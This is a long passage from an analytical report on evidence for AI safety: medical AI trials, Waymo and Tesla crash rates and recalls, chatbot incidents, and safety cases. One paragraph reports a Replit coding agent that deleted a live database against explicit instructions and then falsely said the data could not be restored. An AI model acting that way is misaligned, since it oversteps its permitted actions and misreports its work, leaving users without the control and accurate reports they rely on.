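| MASAI software | Mammograms | Screening staff | One or two radiologists |
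| Bean and colleagues' chatbots | Conversation | A member of the public | The same person |
| AI Consult | Patient record | A clinical officer | The same officer |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both studies used GPT-4o. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who had GPT-4o were worse at naming relevant conditions than people who didn't. In Nairobi, officers who had it made fewer errors, as far as reviewers could tell from the notes. Neither system had a sensor, so sensing can't explain the difference.

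It is harder to say what explains the different results. The clinical officers had medical training, but their tool also gave feedback at fixed points, without relying on them to ask a good question. The comparison groups differed too, with people searching the internet in one trial and clinicians working unaided in the other. AI Consult also benefited from measurements, because the records included vital signs and test results that staff had collected in a standard way. A camera gives IDx-DR the same kind of complete, predictable input, and this may be much of what sensing contributes to reliability in medicine.

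Some tasks require a sensor. The patients in the IDx-DR trial had no symptoms, so no conversation could have revealed which of them had damaged retinas. But needing a sensor for one job does not make a system safer than a chatbot doing another job.

Narrow use mainly made the imaging devices easier to test. IDx-DR gives one of two answers to one question, so researchers could set a threshold in advance and count the errors. Rating the Penda records took 108 doctors, and when two of them rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

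A better experiment would give members of the public and nurses the same chatbot and scenarios, and have half of each group work through a fixed list of questions first. If the list closed most of the gap for the public, developers could build it into the chatbot. If only the nurses did well, patients would need a trained person between them and the chatbot, in an arrangement closer to Penda's.

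## Crash rates of driverless cars

Most of the evidence on driverless taxis comes from dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven, rather than from randomised trials like those of medical AI. Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes its distance. Its taxis have now driven far enough to show that they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but not far enough to show a lower rate of deaths.

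### Waymo's figures and an independent check

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The table compares their crash rates with Waymo's estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
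| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The taxis had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate. These include crashes that other drivers caused. The advantage is largest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected, and much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169.

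An earlier version of this comparison went through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It reports that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and that it did not do significantly worse in any type of crash.

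Reviewers can check how a study calculates crash rates, but Waymo supplies the mileage figures. These are harder to check than the crash reports, which NHTSA publishes. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for its true injury rate to be as high as that of human drivers.

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies testing or running automated vehicles had reported from 2021 to 2024. They removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736 usable reports. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer (60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human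 drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

These three results are not independent because their data overlap. Nearly all of the 50 million miles are also in the peer-reviewed study, and all of that study's miles are in Waymo's current total. The IIHS study is valuable because people outside Waymo decided which crashes to count and what to compare them with.

Both sources suggest that other vehicles usually hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review relied on Waymo's own accounts, which calls for some caution. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on companies' accounts of crashes involving automated vehicles. In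 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact implied that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

### How a crash rate is built

Suppose Waymo's taxis have $c_W$ crashes in $m_W$ miles, human drivers have $c_H$ crashes in $m_H$ miles, and a share $u$ of human crashes never reaches police records. Then

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{c_W / m_W}{(c_H / m_H)\,/\,(1-u)}$$

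Whether driverless Waymos crash more or less often than humans depends on which incidents are counted. They account for 372 of the 736 reports that Teoh and colleagues kept. Dividing all 372 by 50 million miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate. Most of these were minor contacts that a human driver would never have reported. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would have reported gives a rate 88% lower than the human one. Adding 39 "maybe" cases gives their more cautious estimate of 68% lower.

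*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The taxis had 85% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparison was inconclusive for crashes with any damage, because estimates of the human rate differ widely. One estimate for San Francisco was 10.5 crashes per million miles, and another, from recording instruments in ride-hailing cars, was 64.9. Injury crashes are a better measure because the records for human drivers are more complete.

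Police crash records are incomplete. American researchers estimate that they miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall to about 74%. The correction is a national average and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo doesn't apply it to serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it can't account for the differences between Waymo and human drivers in those categories.

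A fair comparison also requires a human crash rate that counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a driverless fleet's rate includes every crash involving one of its own vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. According to Waymo, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet that drove as well as people would look over 70% worse if it were compared with the lower figure.

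Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes also depends on location: it is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The company uses crash records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Waymo's reduction would be only 62% against the national rate of 1.76 that Kusano and colleagues give, but that would compare city taxis partly with drivers in much quieter places.

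### San Francisco and Austin

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS reports 35% fewer crashes. The figures differ partly because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues give a rate of 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 76% lower, but it is based on five crashes.

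Most of the remaining difference comes from the area each source used. During the IIHS study, Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County, the dense northern end of the peninsula. Teoh and colleagues compared it with drivers across the whole urban area, which includes Oakland. Those drivers crash much less often per mile than drivers in San Francisco County. The next table keeps Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 and changes only the human benchmark. The two middle rows use rates from Kusano and colleagues.

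| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, police-reported | 1.27 | 47% |
| San Francisco County, police-reported | 3.98 | 83% |
| County, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 88% |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also weighted by neighbourhood | 6.71 | 90% |

The top row mixes the two sources, so it isn't the IIHS result, but it shows that the choice of area matters far more than the correction or the weighting. The county is the fairer comparison for taxis that stayed inside it. Using the county's police-reported rate of 5.86 instead of the urban area's 2.40 would raise the IIHS figure from 35% to 73%.

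Teoh and colleagues used the larger area because federal mileage figures follow its boundary. Those figures are uncertain, though. The figure for human mileage in the San Francisco area rose by more than a quarter between 2023 and 2024, and the researchers suspect a data error or a change in reporting.

The IIHS and Waymo figures for Austin differ because IIHS had only two crashes to count. It found that Waymo's crash rate there was 3% or 4% higher than the human rate, depending on rounding. Waymo's cars had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. A count that small is consistent with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

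### Three serious crashes against 58 expected

The 95% reduction in serious injuries comes from about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. If crashes happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how much rare events vary by chance. A fleet whose true average over this distance was 8.8 serious crashes would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. One whose true average was 0.6 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes:

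$$\frac{0.6}{58} \approx 1\%, \qquad \frac{8.8}{58} \approx 15\%$$

Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is therefore probably between 1% and 15% of the human benchmark, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the correct figure for human drivers would be 29 serious crashes, and the reduction would still be at least 70%.

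The count may change, because Waymo includes a crash only once a police report confirms a serious injury or death. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If Waymo hasn't yet counted this crash, adding it would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

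The figures also pool many versions of Waymo's software. Human drivers would have about one serious crash in five million miles, so a new version that was only as safe as the average human driver could go that far without one. Waymo therefore can't rely on crash rates to catch a dangerous update quickly.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are rarer still. If a fleet has an average of $\lambda$ fatal crashes per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

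$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo could rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, according to the statistical rule of three.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Waymo's taxis have driven almost that far, but they have been in fatal crashes.

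NBC Bay Area describes a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. A speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a safety driver behind the wheel.

In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. EVWire reports that in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the side of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. As far as the reports show, neither death began with a mistake by the Waymo.

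Two of the three deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers, 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's two are about a third of that, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more.

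The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a different mix of cities and years. Other drivers caused the two crashes, but excluding them would make the comparison fairer only if the benchmark also excluded crashes in which the human driver was not at fault. More driving should settle the question fairly soon. If Waymo had the same rate of fatal crashes over its next 271 million miles, its total would be four, against 12 expected at the human rate. If its true rate matched the human one, a total that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

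### What the figures measure besides the driving software

Waymo's crash rate measures the performance of a whole taxi service, including its lidar and other sensors, maps, operating limits, remote assistance and maintenance. A lower rate doesn't show how much each part contributes, though some of the data rule out a few explanations for it.

Kusano and colleagues report that the taxis in their study avoided thick fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, which could bias a comparison with human drivers. But only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads, so excluding them all would lower the human crash rate by at most 5%. Avoiding bad weather could matter much more in a snowy city, where Waymo's current results are of little use for predicting crash rates.

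Waymo's taxis have fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles, and little of the difference is due to their being newer. Waymo cites a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that covered claims over about 25 million driverless miles. The taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from recent model years.

Some of the reduction that Teoh and colleagues found, especially in injuries, may come from Waymo's taxis driving on slower streets. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways from both sides but couldn't divide the mileage by speed limit. Waymo's own comparison is weighted by neighbourhood, which should deal with part of this problem. It covers only surface streets, although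 the taxis have begun using motorways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human benchmarks for those roads.

Empty taxis also lower the injury rate, because nobody is inside to get hurt. Jang used a federal database that covers all operators and found that about half of driverless vehicles in crashes had nobody on board. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, 44% of these crashes injured someone, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap.

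That percentage measures how often a crash injures someone, not the crash rate. As a rough check, if every crash had been as likely to cause an injury as a crash of an occupied vehicle, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would become about 285, still 72% below its benchmark. Airbag crashes show a similar result. They are down by 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's taxis replace ordinary driving. It doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues also point out that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a service "safe".

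### Tesla with and without a supervising driver

Tesla's systems could in principle help separate the effects of sensors from those of operating domain. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Tesla's robotaxis both use cameras without lidar, but the robotaxis operate without a driver in a few cities, so their domain is closer to Waymo's.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026 in which Tesla's supervised driver assistance was in use, nearly three times as many as in the same months of 2025. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, whereas Tesla claims that drivers using the system have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The share of the system's miles driven in cities also rose from 36% to 42% in about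 a year. City streets have more crashes per mile, so the overall rate could rise even if the software had not got worse.

Hill and Parkinson (2026) use redacted federal records to report three more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A crash rate would measure the driver and the software together, even with mileage by road type and a benchmark for similar cars and drivers. For example, if the software steers towards a cyclist and the driver brakes in time, no crash appears in the data.

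The distances published for Tesla's driverless service have been too short or too vague to establish its crash rate. In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). If that means no injury crashes, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 7.9 per million miles, more than twice Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. Human drivers there would have about a 29% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash.

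Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles in September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and 10 million "autonomous" miles in December. Ten million driverless miles would be enough for a useful comparison, since they would produce about 33 injury crashes at the human rate for Austin and about five at Waymo's rate there. But Tesla didn't make clear whether the 10 million miles include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

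Reports about the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, also lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a total of eight crashes in its first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and the two that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver. Four crashes would be 20 per million miles if the driverless Cybercabs had covered 200,000 miles, but two per million if they had covered two million. Tesla also redacts the crash descriptions in its federal reports, so outsiders can't exclude trivial crashes as Teoh and colleagues did.

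Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage each month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising. This would allow a fair comparison between Tesla's taxis, Waymo's taxis and human drivers. It wouldn't show what lidar contributes, because the two services differ in other ways too. A company would have to test that by running otherwise identical taxis with and without lidar on the same streets, probably with safety drivers at first.

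## Recalls, incidents and what crash rates leave out

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways, partly because of a construction-zone incident that injured nobody. Waymo's crash rate on city streets was still far below that of human drivers. A crash rate includes only the mistakes that end in a crash, so finding the others requires recalls, investigations and incident reports.

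### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). That month the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider operational design domain for the service, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

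Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix the next spring, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June.

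Waymo owns all the affected cars, so the recall meant installing new software. The update was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

After the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo released another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the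 shoulder.

California's restriction took effect on 11 November. The DMV said the new incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after the May incidents, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country, on 18 November according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*.

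On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It had already fixed the junction problem. At the end of November it still had no lasting remedy for the lane-closure problem, so its cars were staying off freeways.

Press reports give different vehicle counts for the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the figure in the June filing. Rivers, who cites the November documents, gives 4,488. The other figures in the table come from federal filings, including NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

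| Recall | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Roadway barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 |

### Temporary rules in a wider domain

When the service began offering freeway trips to the public, its domain grew to include roads where a lane may be open at noon and closed at midnight. A detailed map can place a lane correctly but still show it as open when it is closed. Unless the operator learns of the closure some other way, the car has to recognise it from signs and cones. The limit "no closed lanes" therefore depends on perception, as does the shuttle's limit on roadworks.

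Perception may be only part of the explanation, though. According to Waymo's June filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones correctly. Lidar can measure a cone's position very precisely, but the car needs further knowledge to tell that a row of cones closes the empty lane behind it. Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, where clear lanes don't mean that the car should drive on, involves the same kind of judgement.

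The Phoenix closures were planned, so a schedule could have kept the cars away without any perception. Waymo's remedy included operational changes of this kind. They should help with planned closures, as long as the schedule is accurate, but they can't help when a police officer decides to slow traffic.

### School buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents.

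NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had already designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses, and this had not caused the problem before. After the release, cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

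A later incident in Austin had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus on a clear January morning. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

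The car had been right to stop, but the person gave it a wrong answer. Better perception software might have made the question unnecessary, but the safety of a system that asks for help also depends on the answers it gets. This matters on freeways too, because the June remedy gave remote assistants a larger role when a car enters a construction zone.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the school-bus remedy had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, as Coglianese reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that the public filing does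 not show the total count.

The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence about the size of the problem. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following nine months of school. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds. That would still be a poor result for a remedy meant to stop the behaviour.

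### Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving is more clearly about sensors. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system warned drivers only just before impact, if at all.

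Full Self-Driving relies on the driver as its fallback. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in one second, which is roughly how long a driver takes to react. A warning one second before impact therefore leaves the driver almost no time to brake or steer.

Lidar or radar might have helped in some of these crashes, but not in Austin, where the Waymo had already stopped for the bus. More sensors can therefore address some kinds of failure but not others, and an investigation is a better way to tell them apart than a crash rate.

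### How these failures coexist with low crash rates

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Including freeways would not have changed the comparison much, because the closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions.

A few entries without a collision are also weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each of the 11 entries had an independent chance $p$ of causing a collision, the chance of no collisions was $(1-p)^{11}$. Setting this to 5% gives

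$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/11} \approx 0.24$$

so the record is consistent with a risk of up to about one collision in four entries. The true risk is probably much lower, but the count alone can't establish that. The three cars that entered the same closure on 9 November weren't independent either, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

One more serious crash would lower Waymo's reduction in such crashes only from 95% to 93%, so even a terrible crash might hardly change the average. If its victims were road workers, the overall figure would also not show who was bearing the risk. A driverless fleet could make travel safer for most people while making freeway repairs more dangerous.

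A regulator can reasonably restrict a service with a good crash record. California's DMV acted because cars kept entering places where people were working, and waiting for enough collisions to calculate a rate would have meant waiting for workers to be hit.

### One fault across a fleet

Human drivers make mistakes for different reasons, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drivers reach a confusing road closure and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading it. On average, five will enter the closed road, and there will almost never be more than 15. Now suppose 100 cars share software that has a 5% chance of misreading the closure, and any misreading affects every car. The average is still five, but usually no cars will enter, and one time in 20 all 100 will.

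The Waymo incidents clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three together near Burlingame. The school-bus fault also spread with one software release. Real cars won't always act alike, though, because they don't approach a closure in exactly the same position or traffic.

Shared software makes repair faster as well. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and it would be impossible to correct a shared bad habit in 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But updates can also introduce new dangers. In the August release, a change to one part of the software made a harmless feature dangerous, and testing the changed part alone might not have revealed this.

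Errors in language models can spread in a similar way, since many companies build on the same few models. But deployments differ in their instructions, documents and tools, so a faulty update may harm some and leave others unaffected.

### Three language model incidents

In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a wrong answer about bereavement fares and linked to a page on the airline's website that had the correct rule. The chatbot may not have used a language model, so the case is better evidence about bounded chatbots than about language models.

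New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer questions from business owners, using Microsoft's AI service and the city's own web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that it was giving illegal advice, such as that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. The city strengthened its warnings but left the chatbot online.

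In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then incorrectly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

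| | Was it bounded? | Did it have current information? | Known harm | Who could require a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Yes, to airline questions | The right rule was on a linked page | One customer lost about 650 Canadian dollars | The airline; the tribunal awarded only compensation |
| New York City | Yes, to business questions | It drew on city web pages | Unknown | The city government |
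| Replit | Partly, to software projects | Yes, through its tools | Deleted data, later restored | Replit |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes, by road and area | Yes, from sensors | No injuries reported in the autumn incidents | California's DMV and NHTSA |

All three systems were limited to a narrow subject, which was not enough to prevent error. Lack of information explains little, because the airline's policy and the city's laws were already in writing and Replit's agent was working directly on the database. As with the vision-language models that answered without using the image, access to the right information didn't guarantee that the output would depend on it.

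Replit's case is most like Waymo's because the agent acted where it had been told not to. Lemkin gave that instruction only as text, whereas keeping the agent away from the live database enforces the limit in ordinary code. No comparable change would make a chatbot give correct legal advice.

The known harm was modest, but in New York the actual harm may have been greater. If a business owner took workers' tips on the chatbot's advice, the owner and the workers might never have found out that the advice was wrong.

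The clearest difference, in the right-hand column, is who decides what must be fixed. California could take Waymo off the freeways within two days of the Burlingame incident, and federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it and provide a remedy. With the chatbots and the coding agent, the organisation that deployed the system mostly decided for itself what to fix. The difference comes from decades of vehicle regulation, and text systems could be regulated in the same way.

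### Who has to report what

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck and injured a child near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, and the agency opened an investigation.

The order covers crashes, so it doesn't capture a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nothing. Details of the freeway incidents became public largely through recall filings, which describe a defect only after the company has decided there is one. Bystanders' videos and school bus cameras filled some gaps. Unlike a car's mistakes, which happen in public, a chatbot's are usually seen by one person, who may not recognise them.

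Language models have no general equivalent of the crash-reporting order. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents. Neither wrong advice about fares or tips nor Replit's deleted database would meet California's definition.

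Public lists of AI incidents rely mostly on voluntary reports or news coverage. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor whose entry *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S.* (2026) has a summary written by AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* combines all 13 freeway entries from April and May into one incident. Grouping them makes sense for a list of causes, but someone counting robotaxi failures could get 1 or 13 from the same events.

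Nor can such lists give failure rates. If a list contains $n$ incidents, a share $r$ of all incidents reaches the list, and people use the system $m$ times, then

$$\text{incidents per use} = \frac{n}{r\,m}$$

The list gives only $n$. Suppose it has 20 entries for taxis and 20 for chatbots, but includes half of all taxi incidents and only one in 10,000 chatbot incidents. The true totals would be 40 and 200,000. Chatbots might still have the lower rate per use if people used them often enough.

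Estimating $r$ is the hardest part. A company could estimate a chatbot's error rate by checking a random sample of conversations, without relying on complaints. Waymo could similarly count how often its cars pass a closure correctly as well as how often they enter one. Without both counts, outsiders can't tell whether 11 entries in six weeks came from a hundred encounters or a hundred thousand.

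## Safety arguments made before deployment

Crash rates and incident reports exist only once a system is in use. Before carrying passengers, a driverless taxi company has to argue from tests, analysis and assumptions that its cars will be safe enough. Engineers call this written argument a safety case, and regulators increasingly expect one for driverless cars.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this taxi service is acceptably safe on these streets". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, such as a test result. Every step also depends on assumptions. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assumptions about the environment as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering.

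In an invented safety case for self-driving taxis, the top claim is that they will have at most one serious-injury crash per 50 million miles, about a tenth of the human rate, on mapped city streets without ice or dense fog.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have found the important hazards | Hazard analysis, local crash records | Next year's streets will be much like last year's |
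| The taxi stays inside its operating domain | Tests of the map limits and fog monitor | The fog monitor works when the cameras don't |
| Inside the domain, it avoids other road users | Simulation, track tests, supervised driving | Test situations are as common on the streets as the developers think |
| After a fault, it stops safely | Tests with sensors and computers switched off | The place where it stops is safe |
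| The company finds and fixes new problems | Monitoring and incident reports | Updates don't add worse problems |

A reviewer looks for ways each row could be false, and Waymo's history suggests some. Its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall, and one of its software updates caused cars to drive past stopped school buses.

The top claim allows up to 20 serious crashes per billion miles, and a single overlooked hazard can make it false. Suppose tests show that all the listed hazards together cause 10. If the developers missed a situation that arises once per million miles and ends in serious injury one time in 20, it adds another 50 per billion miles.

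### Hazards without a fault

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that ISO 21448 extends the analysis to functions that work correctly but are inadequate for the situation. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from a camera that has no fault.

Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a limitation of the system into dangerous behaviour. They can respond to a known condition by changing the design or narrowing the operating domain. They run many simulations and test drives to find unknown conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these experiments as often massive but still incomplete. Critics suggest adding formal methods, which use mathematical analysis that can in principle cover every case within a given context.

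UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case supported by evidence, including evidence about fallbacks, but doesn't prescribe a design. It also sets extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, the claim that a taxi won't hit pedestrians might depend on the taxi staying at least one metre away from them. If one taxi often gets closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the software or the safety case is probably wrong.

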